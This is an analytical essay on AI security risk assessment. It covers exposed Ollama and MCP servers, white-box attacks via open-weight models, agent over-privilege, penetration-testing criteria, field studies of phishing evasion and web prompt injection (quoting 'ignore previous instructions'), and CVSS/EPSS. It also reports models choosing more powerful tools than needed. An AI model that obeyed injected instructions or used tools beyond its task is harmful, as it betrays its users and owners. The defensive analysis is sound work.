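In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys observed 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. But 36% of them appeared only once, and about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. An attacker looking for a dependable target therefore has far fewer than 175,108 to choose from.

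About 48% of the hosts advertised "tool calling", the ability to make a model run functions in other software. SentinelLABS considers open hosts with this ability the most serious risk in its data. But the figure comes from descriptions that the hosts returned, and the researchers didn't test the tools. A model that supports tool calling may not have access to any valuable tools.

### Open connections to tools

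Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as a customer database or a calendar, to any agent that connects to it. If the server doesn't check who is connecting, an attacker can use the tools without having to fool a model.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55% of which required no authentication. In a random sample of these open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer system that let anyone read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Counting open servers would give each demonstration the same weight as the customer system.

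The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard method for granting access to online accounts, and found at least one security flaw in every one. These servers were probably weaker than average, so the result doesn't show that all OAuth servers are flawed. The researchers had found 2,428 such servers but couldn't test most of them, including 316 behind strict company access controls.

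In July 2026, Padilla's *Exposed by Design* probed how MCP servers behaved. Padilla confirmed 640 servers, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, so at most 16% of the tested servers had a reportable vulnerability. Some were severe, such as a flaw that let an outsider send commands to a database. Across the 640 servers, 687 tools could run system commands without any access control.

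Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, while only 41% had no authentication at all. Exposure also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

These scans show that tens of thousands of owners give strangers more access than most researchers assume, often including the ability to change or delete things. The scans can't replace the survey's 32.8% figure, because they miss systems behind company firewalls and so can't measure what share of all AI systems is exposed.

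The scans also miss agents like the bank's assistant, which have no public address but read what outsiders write. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) cites research showing that agents become critical to security when they process such content while holding tools that can do harm. Counting those agents would require access to companies' internal records. The nearest public figure is from SentinelLABS, which found that 22% of exposed Ollama hosts could process images, where attackers can also hide instructions. That figure doesn't show how many of those hosts ever receive an image from a stranger.

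### What attackers learn from open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. When a company builds on such a model, attackers have white-box knowledge of the base model, even if the company keeps its own version secret. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned a third-party model, meaning that they trained it further on their own data. Participants weren't asked how many of those models were open-weight, so the 4.1% for white-box evasion leaves out an unknown number of systems whose attackers could study the base model.

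The attacker in *FRAUDability* had to collect data and train a stand-in for the bank's detector. When a company builds its system by fine-tuning an open-weight model, the model's developer has already published a stand-in. The attacker can search it for weaknesses using gradients and try as many inputs as their own computers can handle. The company's query limit doesn't apply to the copy, and nobody sees the failed attempts. The attacker needs to query the real system only to find out which attacks still work on it. Some will fail, because fine-tuning changes the parameters and the company may have added other defences.

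The attacker also has to know which base model the company used. In the sample from Hou and colleagues, 75% of Ollama services listed their models to anyone who asked. Without a list, an attacker could often guess. SentinelLABS found that the same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, ranked highest by every measure it used, and that 48% of hosts had a model in one particular compressed format. If the owner hasn't modified the model, an attacker can download an exact copy, including the compression, and lacks only the owner's instructions and documents.

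SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in a popular format could affect many of these systems at once. It doesn't report such a flaw, and its sample is skewed towards open-weight models because Ollama is designed to run downloaded models. Even so, open-weight models, like Cylance's software, are an exception to Raff and colleagues' conclusion that white-box attacks are impractical. The assessor should assume that attackers know the base model, whatever their skill.

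### How owners rate impact

How much an attack matters also depends on the harm it can do, which system owners usually rate themselves. In FRAME, described by Shapira and colleagues, owners judge how serious a breach of privacy, integrity or availability would be. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a similar method, developed partly at the government agency GovTech Singapore, for AI agents. Owners rate impact from 1 to 5 based on the agent's field of work, its task, the sensitivity of its data and how critical the system is. They rate likelihood on a similar scale and address only the risks that reach a chosen threshold on both.

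Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. One researches topics on the web, and its owners rate prompt injection from malicious websites 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The other writes and runs code for simple web applications. Its owners rate the deletion of files or databases 3 for impact, because the agent works only in a test environment, and 4 for likelihood. Of 38 possible risks for the research agent, 10 reach the thresholds. For the coding agent, 25 of 48 do, but its owners chose a lower threshold for likelihood, so these counts don't show how much riskier it is.

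Owners are well placed to judge access and potential harm because they know which data is sensitive and who relies on the system, but their ratings can differ. The research agent can only plan, converse and search the web, yet it is rated 4, partly because it could damage the company's reputation. Another owner might give that a 2. Like the ratings in *STRIDE-AI*, these numbers only rank categories, so they are hard to use in the basic formula.

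### The most an agent can do

For some kinds of harm, an assessor can calculate an upper limit from the agent's tools and data. Suppose the bank lets its assistant refund disputed payments of up to €500 without approval. The assistant handles 200 cases a day, and staff would notice a problem within three days. The most it could wrongly refund is:

€500 × 200 × 3 = €300,000

This figure requires no estimate of the attacker's skill or the model's robustness. A real attack would probably cost the bank less, since the attacker would need to get text into every case file to reach this limit. Daily checks would reduce the limit to €100,000. Removing the system's power to make refunds would reduce it to zero, although a misleading summary could still persuade an investigator to approve a refund.

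An agent's permissions are often much wider than its task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that uses a common type of access token for GitHub, a service where programmers store code. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Even if the user asks the agent to correct only one file, the potential harm still extends to all of those repositories.

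Add-ons can also take actions beyond what they need to do their job. *SkillScope* (2026) found that this was widespread in "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Its counts by category imply that about 6,600 skills had this problem. Most of the excess actions came from instructions written in ordinary language, which a check of the code alone would miss.

Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that most of the eleven models tested sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one was sufficient. The better models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so less than 10% of the time, but the rate rose substantially after a tool had failed. A more careful model reduces the expected harm from ordinary use but not the maximum possible harm, because an attacker who takes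 control of the agent can call any tool it has.

Assessing one agent alone may also set the limit too low if agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* addresses permissions that combine across a company. For example, one agent might read customers' emails but be unable to make payments, while another makes payments on the first agent's recommendation. Neither seems dangerous alone, but together they could let a customer's email lead to a payment.

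### Why a chosen error costs more

Raff and colleagues' equation assigns a separate cost to errors that attackers cause. When that cost was ten times the cost of an ordinary error, it was enough to justify a much less accurate model. The difference can be far larger, because attackers choose which cases to target, while ordinary errors occur in low-stakes and high-stakes cases alike.

Suppose an assistant sorts security alerts for a company. One alert in 1,000 concerns a real intrusion, and missing it costs €1 million. The other 999 are false alarms that cost nothing to ignore. If the assistant downgrades alerts at random, each downgrade costs €1,000 on average. An intruder who can make it downgrade one alert will choose the one about the intrusion, so the same mistake will cost 1,000 times as much.

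Attackers can also exploit the same error repeatedly. A fraudster who finds a payment that gets past the bank's detector will use it on card after card until the bank reacts. The impact rating should therefore reflect the worst case an attacker could select and how often they could repeat it before someone intervened. An owner who bases the rating on a typical mistake will set it too low.

### Judging a test by the objective that fails

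In ordinary penetration tests, hired experts try to break into a system, and success usually means gaining unauthorised access or control. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that this definition misses attacks like the one on the alert assistant. That intruder, who steals no password and changes no software, may only need to plant a sentence in a web page or file name that the assistant will read.

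One proposal is to count an attack as successful if a realistic attacker can make the AI's behaviour violate an objective that the system exists to serve. Testers first write down the objectives, then identify which of the AI's behaviours affect each objective and how an attacker could influence those behaviours. Before testing, they define what counts as a failure. They then run the attacks repeatedly, because a model may respond differently each time, and report the evidence linking the attacker's action to the failed objective.

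Suppose the bank's objective is that every summary must include the customer's evidence against the merchant. The proposal distinguishes five results:

| Result | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A merchant's text makes the assistant leave out the evidence |
| Conditional penetration | This happens only when the assistant is allowed to open links |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The text changes the tone of the summary, but the evidence is still there |
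| Model failure unrelated to security | The assistant leaves out evidence when nobody has tried to influence it |
| No penetration observed | Every summary in the test includes the evidence |

In their alert assistant example, Allahbakhsh and colleagues first run the test without the planted text to separate the attack's effect from ordinary model errors. If the bank's assistant left out evidence from 4% of ordinary summaries and from 30% of those with planted text, the attack would account for about 26 percentage points. Without the first run, the testers would attribute all 30 points to the attack.

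This approach makes a success rate clearer, because an attack that changes 95% of summaries without hiding any evidence no longer counts as a 95% success. It also lets the bank attach a cost to each failure, such as the average refund it would wrongly refuse. But Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no results from a real test of their example, so nobody yet knows whether different teams would reach the same verdict on the same system.

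The results also depend on how complete the list of objectives is. If the bank lists only the objective about evidence, a tester could make the assistant copy another customer's address into a summary and still have to report that no penetration occurred.

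## What is known about how attackers choose

A list of objectives shows testers which failures would matter, but not which ones attackers will try to cause. Many security specialists believe that attackers usually pick the simplest method that might work. If they are right, the bank should pay for account checks and cheap filters before it pays for a robust model. The belief is hard to test because most records include only attacks that somebody noticed and omit the methods that attackers rejected.

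Recent claims about attackers' preferences also rest partly on old evidence. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues wrote that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods", such as phishing and stolen passwords. They cite two earlier papers for this and present no new data. One is the study by Apruzzese and colleagues, whose phishing data date from July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT.

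Each kind of evidence covers a different group of attackers.

| Evidence | Attacks it covers | Attacks it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of practitioners | Those that staff noticed and remember | Those that looked like ordinary errors |
| Incident databases | Those that somebody made public | Failed attempts, and cases that victims kept quiet |
| Company threat reports | Those that a company caught and chose to describe | Those it didn't catch or prefers not to discuss |
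| Decoy systems | All attacks on a system built to attract them | Those by people who want something a decoy doesn't have |
| Studies of live attacks | Those in the traffic or web pages that researchers collected | Those that the search method can't recognise |
| Competitions and paid tests | Those by invited attackers | Those that pay only if the attacker can turn them into money |

### What practitioners have noticed

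For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) gave 139 practitioners an anonymous questionnaire with 32 questions. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) had encountered a circumvention of an AI system or workflow, and the researchers then asked what had happened.

| What the 24 described | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another attack not specific to machine learning, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
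| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five people, 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning. Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. One of the two poisoning replies was vague. The other described staff at a partner company who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work.

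The labellers may have wanted only to keep their jobs, which doesn't fit the usual picture of an attacker who wants money. An assessor who began with a list of likely thieves would have left them out. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic for most companies, but the labellers already had access to the data.

The count also depends on how participants understood the question. When asked later about membership inference, one participant described users who tested comments to see which ones triggered the company's spam filters, then shared what they learned. This is evasion by trial and error, but it isn't among the five cases because the participant mentioned it in answer to a different question.

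Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit for attacking and defending models. The sample may therefore overrepresent people who look out for such attacks. But even attentive staff can't report an evasion they mistook for a model error.

The researchers found no link between whether an organisation had experienced a circumvention and its size, its industry or how long it had used machine learning. But there were only 24 cases, most of them not clearly attacks on models, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference and don't show that attackers ignore these factors.

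### What reaches the incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about harm or failures involving AI. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues found two results when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

A broader search produced far more results but few additional attacks. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) used keywords such as "attack" and software that compares the meaning of texts to find 254 records dated 2018 to 2024. Only 18 of these matched a technique in ATLAS or in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Removing duplicates left 12 attacks, none of them among the 26 cases in ATLAS at the time.

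Four of the 12 are direct prompt injections, in which users type the malicious instructions themselves. Another four involve evading a model. The remaining four involve neither, and at least one of them, Tek Fog, seems not to be an attack on an AI system. Foundjem and colleagues describe this case in the most detail. Tek Fog is an app that political operatives in India reportedly used to hijack trending topics and dormant messaging accounts. It targeted people, and the researchers say only that it "may use" a language model.

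The 12 cases and ATLAS's 26 are not all attacks by criminals, because ATLAS includes exercises, such as one in which Microsoft's own security testers attacked a service on its Azure cloud. Foundjem and colleagues also add 55 attacks from research papers, for a total of 93, which they call real-world scenarios. Catalogues like this are useful for working out what might happen to a system. They are weaker evidence of what attackers prefer, because they mix the choices of criminals with those of researchers, who have good reasons to try something new.

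In more recent counts from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and a separate collection on AI agents, Pustozerova and colleagues report that a growing number of incidents involve agents and that "a significant fraction" of those are security-related. But the number of agents in use has grown too, so more incidents doesn't necessarily mean that any one agent is in more danger. The security count also includes incidents with an official vulnerability number, which identifies a flaw. Companies often get one after a researcher reports a flaw that no criminal has used.

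### What incident reports leave out

An incident report usually explains what went wrong with the system. To study how attackers choose, a researcher would also need to know what the attacker wanted, what else they tried, how long it took and where they went afterwards. Pustozerova and colleagues accept that security reports need more information about the attacker than accident reports do, but the 17 elements they propose recording all describe the agent and its surroundings, such as its tools, memory and messages to other agents. Some of these would help trace an attack to its source, but none would show that the attacker had spent a month attacking the bank's fraud detector before turning to its assistant.

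The EU's AI Act leaves another gap. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, but the duty depends on harm, not on whether someone took control of the system. If a merchant's hidden instructions changed a summary and an investigator noticed before it caused harm, the provider would not have to report it. Nor would it have to report failed attempts, although they are the best evidence of what attackers try first. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short to trace an attack prepared gradually.

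Some remedies would make the reports less useful for this purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing narrative with broad categories to protect privacy and trade secrets. That might persuade more companies to report, but the labellers' motive in the 2022 survey emerged only because people could answer in their own words, and a checkbox for "poisoning" would not have recorded it. Attackers who know the reporting scheme may also design attacks that don't show up in it.

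### Phishing pages in the wild

Researchers can examine live attacks directly instead of relying on reports. Apruzzese and colleagues got access to the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to check logos, login forms and the general look of a page. The detector sends pages it can't classify with confidence to a human analyst.

In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs. It was unsure about 9,174 of those that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages until they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector, which took about 4,600 screenshots. At that rate, all 9,174 pages would include about 200.

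The pages used basic tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping parts of the image (20). Some left out the name (16) or the logo (13), and six left out both. The tallies for all eleven tricks total 147, so many pages used more than one. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades to confuse software that reads text in images.

This is good evidence that crude changes can confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that phishers prefer them, because the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. If a phisher had optimised a page well enough for the detector to confidently rate it "safe", no analyst would have seen it. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they could easily have missed very small changes.

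A blurred logo doesn't show how the phisher arrived at it, since a guess and a long computer search might produce the same picture. In slides for a conference in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues asked "Do real attackers compute gradients?" and answered "We cannot prove it (yet)," which is more cautious than their paper's title. They argue that phishers would choose the easier method because it works. This is plausible, but they inferred it from economic incentives and did not observe phishers making the choice.

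*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) gives a different impression. It examines emails that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and that recipients then reported, and it describes sophisticated evasion as increasingly common. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the techniques this one calls sophisticated need not involve attacking a model. But a study of samples that a detector classified with low confidence is likely to find clumsier attackers than a study of samples that the detector missed. Relying on recipients' reports also leaves out the emails that fooled the recipients.

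Crude tricks that get a phishing page past a detector can also make it less convincing to people, which the detector's logs don't record. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people in two equal groups. Each person judged whether 15 screenshots were genuine. In one group, the fakes were ordinary phishing pages. In the other, they were a mix of pages the researchers had altered to fool their own detector and real evasive pages from the set of 100.

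People spotted the real evasive pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. A phisher who blurs a logo may therefore get past more filters but fool fewer of the people who see the page. Three of the four alterations made in the laboratory, including a new background image, fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing did. Only the fourth, added typing errors, made the pages easier to spot. The phishers might therefore have had better options, although the laboratory pages had to get past a different detector. Yuan and colleagues told the participants to look for phishing, so people in ordinary life would probably miss more of both the evasive and the ordinary pages.

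### Prompt injection on the open web

The largest field measurement of prompt injection among these studies is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026). Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked all 27,860 matches, using automatic grouping and manual review. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems, on 9,676 pages.

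That is about one page in 124,000. The pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, or one in 87,000, and several of the most common injections appeared on a single host. The injection count therefore depends heavily on how many pages a few sites have. Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312 injections, bringing the total to 15,387.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators, not intruders, wrote 80.6% of these instructions, often in the technical headers that a server sends with a page and that visitors don't see. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a site, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% from users who posted comments. These last two groups most resemble the dishonest merchant who writes to the bank's assistant.

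The aims varied too. Across all the sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, and about 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by making them behave in a way no person would. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for instance by telling the model to treat a page as the authoritative source on its subject. The most common wording told the model to return a series of random numbers. To whoever runs the crawler, these are all attacks, but many of the people who wrote them would say they were defending their site.

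The study shows that simple injections exist in large numbers, but not what share of all injections they make up. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections it found, and 99% directly tell the model to drop its task and do something else. However, the researchers found them by searching for phrases of that kind. Their search would have missed an injection written as an ordinary sentence, such as a note that refunds for this product need no approval.

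Khodayari and colleagues also tested how well the injections work, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised web pages presented in four formats. The injections succeeded most often, 8% of the time, against smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the success rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95% of the time against some defences. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the people who wrote the web page injections clearly weren't using the best methods available.

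A site operator can include a prompt injection with every page of a site by adding one line to the server's headers. This takes almost no effort, and the operator is no worse off if the injection fails, so even a 1% success rate may be worth having. Operators also seldom see what a crawler did with a page, so they can't improve the wording by trial and error.

### Company reports and decoy systems

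A company that runs a large service can see more than any outside researcher, because it can link several accounts to one group, follow the group for months and record failed attempts. A threat report based on these records can establish that criminals use a method, but it is less reliable on how often they use it. The company can count only the attackers it caught, and it has more to gain from publishing its successes than its failures.

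Facebook's account of its spam defences, published as a case study by Apruzzese and colleagues, shows why attackers' options matter as much as their preferences. A spammer has to get through four layers, which check whether software is performing the action, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether it behaves differently from normal accounts, and finally whether the content breaks the rules. Only the last layer resembles the classifiers that most researchers attack.

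A spammer blocked by Facebook usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The automation layer also stops the rapid repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. If few spammers run optimised attacks on the final classifier, one reason may be that they can't get enough feedback from it. That reason would be specific to Facebook's system and might not apply to a company that lets anyone query its model and see the score.

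A decoy system, or honeypot, is a machine or account that exists only to attract attackers. Nobody has an honest reason to use it, so its owner doesn't have to separate attacks from normal traffic. It can record everything a visitor does, in order, including what they try after the first refusal. A bank could put a fake support assistant online that appears able to issue refunds. If most visitors pasted in a well-known prompt injection and left when it failed, the bank would learn that these opportunists don't persist.

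A bank that runs a decoy would learn much less about organised fraudsters than about less selective attackers. Organised fraudsters have reason to study the real bank, and they may recognise a fake or ignore a target they have never heard of. A decoy also has no real money to steal, so anyone who checks whether a refund arrives will soon lose interest. Decoys are therefore best for measuring low-effort attacks aimed at large numbers of systems, which are also the most likely to be simple.

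### Why contestants and paid testers choose differently

Competitions offer the most detailed records, because the organisers see every attempt. But entrants adapt their attacks to the rules. In the 2021 phishing contest, using fewer queries improved a team's ranking. The eventual winners had planned to copy the detectors and search the copies for weaknesses, which takes many queries, but they dropped the plan when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred.

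A criminal might well have made the opposite choice, because the fourth-place team seems to have automated its 9,982 queries, which probably took little human effort. The winners didn't need gradients, but their changes to the pages' code took a lot of expertise, so evidence that attackers rarely compute gradients doesn't show that their attacks are easy.

Entrants in the contest also avoided much of a phisher's work. They could see each detector's estimate of how likely a page was to be phishing. To test a page against the commercial detector in the field study, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. The entrants also didn't have to register domains, fool victims, move stolen money or worry about the police.

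Paid testers have different incentives again. A firm that charges the bank €50,000 for two weeks' work earns the same fee whether the attack it finds would bring a thief €2,000 or €2 million. It has a reason to look for surprising attacks, which make a better report, even if no thief would bother with them. Testers also face limits that criminals don't. Their contract probably forbids bribing staff or using stolen cards, and they have to stop after two weeks.

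Tests can therefore overstate some risks and understate others. They are most informative when testers capable of an elaborate attack take an ordinary route. In the Azure exercise that Foundjem and colleagues describe, Microsoft's testers read the company's published research and then used valid accounts to enter its internal network. They found the model and its training data there before designing inputs to fool the model. Their white-box attack depended on ordinary access, as Raff and colleagues expect such attacks to do.

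### Three explanations for simple attacks

If most recorded attacks are simple, that may be because simple methods work well enough that attackers don't need better ones. Or complex attacks may be common but go unnoticed, or the targets may not yet have been worth the effort of a complex attack. These explanations lead to different forecasts, so the bank needs to know which applies to its own systems.

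A small calculation shows how they differ. Suppose a simple attack on the bank costs €1,000 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a complex one costs €31,000 and succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker who gains V from a success expects to make:

simple attack: 0.2 × V − €1,000

complex attack: 0.8 × V − €31,000

The complex attack is the better choice only if V is more than €50,000. The table shows what the attacker would do at three values of V, before and after the bank blocks the simple attack completely.

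| Gain from a success (V) | Profit from simple attack | Profit from complex attack | Choice now | Choice after the bank blocks simple attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | €5,000 | −€7,000 | Simple | None |
| €45,000 | €8,000 | €5,000 | Simple | Complex |
| €100,000 | €19,000 | €49,000 | Complex | Complex |

At €30,000, the target isn't worth a complex attack. At €45,000 it is, but a simple attack is more profitable. The bank's records would look the same in both cases. At €100,000, the attacker already uses the complex method, but if nobody recognises it, the records might still contain only simple attacks by other people.

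The value of a cheap filter depends on which row applies. In the first row, the filter stops the attacks. In the second, it pushes the attacker towards a method that succeeds four times as often, which could increase the bank's expected loss. In the third, it makes no difference. The thresholds would also change if AI tools made complex attacks cheaper. If a complex attack cost €7,000 instead of €31,000, the attacker would prefer it whenever V was more than €10,000.

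### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most direct way to separate the first two rows is to block simple attacks and watch how attackers respond. If they give up or move to another bank, the target wasn't worth more effort to them. If they come back with better methods, they had used simple ones because those were enough. The bank would need to follow the same groups over time, because a fall in the total number of attacks could hide a few groups that had become more dangerous. It would also need to watch its other channels.

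Comparing targets would also help. If attackers avoid complex attacks because the gains are too small, those attacks should be more common against systems where attackers could gain more. If simple methods are sufficient, their use should depend more on how well each system blocks them than on what it protects. Valuable systems often have better defences, so a fair comparison would need targets with similar defences but different potential gains. The 2022 survey recorded company size and industry, but neither is a good measure of what an attacker could gain.

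To find attacks that have gone unnoticed, somebody has to examine the inputs a system accepted instead of those it flagged. The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend would do this if the checkers had another way of recognising an attack. The bank has one for fraud, because many customers eventually complain about payments they didn't make, however the fraudster got them past the model. The bank could have specialists reconstruct how a random sample of those payments got through. Payments that repeatedly scored just below the blocking threshold, for example, might suggest that someone had been searching for the threshold.

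This would be harder for the investigators' assistant, since nobody complains about a sentence that a summary left out. The bank would have to compare a random sample of summaries with the original files, including files without suspicious wording. Otherwise, as with the keyword search, it would find only the injections it already knew how to recognise.

The existing studies don't settle how attackers choose, but they fit some explanations better than others in particular cases. The phishing pages suggest that simple tricks can be sufficient, although the sample was likely to miss better ones. The emails that passed every filter at five companies show that attackers can do more when they face good defences, so at least some targets are probably worth the effort. On the open web, attackers use injections even though most fail, so "sufficient" can't mean "usually successful" there. A better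 explanation is that the stakes are low and the injections take very little effort, but neither is likely to be true of attacks on an assistant that can approve refunds.

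## Whether risk scores predict attacks

A risk score can be useful even if nobody knows how attackers choose their methods, as long as the systems it rates highest later have the most security incidents. To check that, researchers need records of what happened to many scored systems. Such records exist for ordinary software but mostly not for AI, so software is the best place to test this kind of scoring.

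A method that divides risk into factors should pass three tests. Two assessors who examine the same system should give it similar scores. The score should change when the relevant facts change. Attackers should hit high-scoring systems more often than low-scoring ones, or do more damage there. The third test matters most, and agreement between assessors can't replace it. If a bank scored its systems by the number of letters in their names, every assessor would give the same scores, but those scores would not predict attacks.

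### How CVSS separates the factors

The usual system for scoring software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes it. The current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), sorts the facts about a flaw into four groups.

| Group | What it describes | Side |
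|---|---|---|
| Base | Qualities that are the same for every user and don't change over time, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network | Mostly system |
| Threat | Whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, or have code that would let them | Attacker |
| Environmental | How one organisation uses the software and what depends on it | System |
| Supplemental | Extra information that doesn't affect the score, such as whether attackers can automate the attack | Both |

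Software makers and researchers publish the base values. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, points out that only the organisation using the software can supply the threat and environmental values, and that before version 4.0 only one group of values was used in practice. Version 4.0 therefore has labels that show what a score includes. CVSS-B is the base score alone, while CVSS-BTE also covers threat and environment. According to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), FIRST wanted the labels to reinforce the idea that CVSS is more than its base score.

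FIRST's *cvss v40 user guide* (2023) explains that if the user supplies no threat or environmental values, the CVSS calculation assumes the most severe ones. A score calculated from base metrics alone therefore assumes that attackers are already exploiting the flaw in a highly sensitive setting. Like worst-case testing, it can't show which of many severe flaws anyone will attack. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", but many organisations still use it as one.

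*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed evaluators and found that 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, although 80% still found it useful. The survey recorded opinions about agreement, but even small disagreements matter when organisations have a rule such as "repair everything that scores 7 or more". Two companies with that rule will treat the same flaw differently if one company's evaluator rates it 6.9 and the other's rates it 7.1.

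### Severity and actual exploitation

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested whether severity scores predict attacks. They took 49,599 flaws from the US national database and checked which ones appeared in the security company Symantec's records of attacks on its customers. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| CVSS score | Flaws in the database | Flaws with recorded attacks | Share |
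|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to under 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Under 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

The score does help predict attacks somewhat, since attackers had used the most severe flaws about seven times as often as the least severe. But more than 90% of even the most severe flaws had no recorded attacks, and about half of the flaws that attackers did use scored below 9. A team that repaired everything scoring 6 or more would have fixed 56% of all flaws, including 79% of the exploited ones. Repairing the same number of flaws at random would have fixed 56% of the exploited ones.

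These raw counts could mislead if, for example, Symantec didn't monitor some of the software in the database. Allodi and Massacci therefore used the case-control method that linked smoking to lung cancer. The cases were the exploited flaws, and the controls were random samples of flaws with similar characteristics. They drew these samples 400 times. In the results they emphasise, the mix of impacts in the samples was similar to that of the exploited flaws. About 5% of the flaws that scored 6 or more had recorded attacks, against 1.4% of those that scored less.

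They describe this as a reduction in risk of about 3.5 percentage points and conclude that repairing flaws by score alone achieves very little. That conclusion understates the score's value. The higher rate is 3.6 times the lower one, and the gap in percentage points is small mainly because exploitation is rare. Matching the samples on impact also hides some of the score's value, because impact is one of its two main components. Even so, 95% of the repairs in the higher group would have gone to flaws with no recorded attacks.

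Information about attackers predicted attacks much better than risk scores did. Criminals sell "exploit kits", packages of ready-made attacks, and 76% of the flaws in those kits appeared in Symantec's records. Only 4% of the flaws that had published demonstration code but weren't in a kit appeared there. But the kits covered just 114 flaws, so a team that repaired only those would have missed more than 90% of the exploited ones.

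The study also shows a weakness in the exploitability score, the part of CVSS meant to reflect how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Nearly every flaw had an exploitability score between 8 and 10, whether or not attackers had used it, so the score barely affected the ranking.

Difficulty mattered in combination with impact. Among exploited flaws of medium difficulty, 84% had a high impact, compared with 25% of all flaws of that difficulty in the database. For easy flaws, the difference was much smaller (32% against 18%). Attackers seem to make an extra effort only when the result is worth it, as the economic view of attackers predicts. A formula that scores difficulty and impact separately and multiplies them would not capture this pattern.

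The study used an older version of CVSS. Symantec's records leave out most attacks aimed at a single organisation, and they show whether anyone had exploited a flaw but not how often.

### Forecasting exploitation from data

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw, not the flaw's severity. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the EPSS score as the probability of exploitation activity in the next 30 days. EPSS recalculates this probability daily for every flaw with a CVE number, the standard public identifier.

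According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, the model uses about 1,400 signals. It uses gradient boosting, which adds many small decision trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees learn from past records which signals tend to come before exploitation. One signal is published attack code, which a separate program finds and classifies. A final step, calibration, adjusts the forecasts so that attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% forecast.

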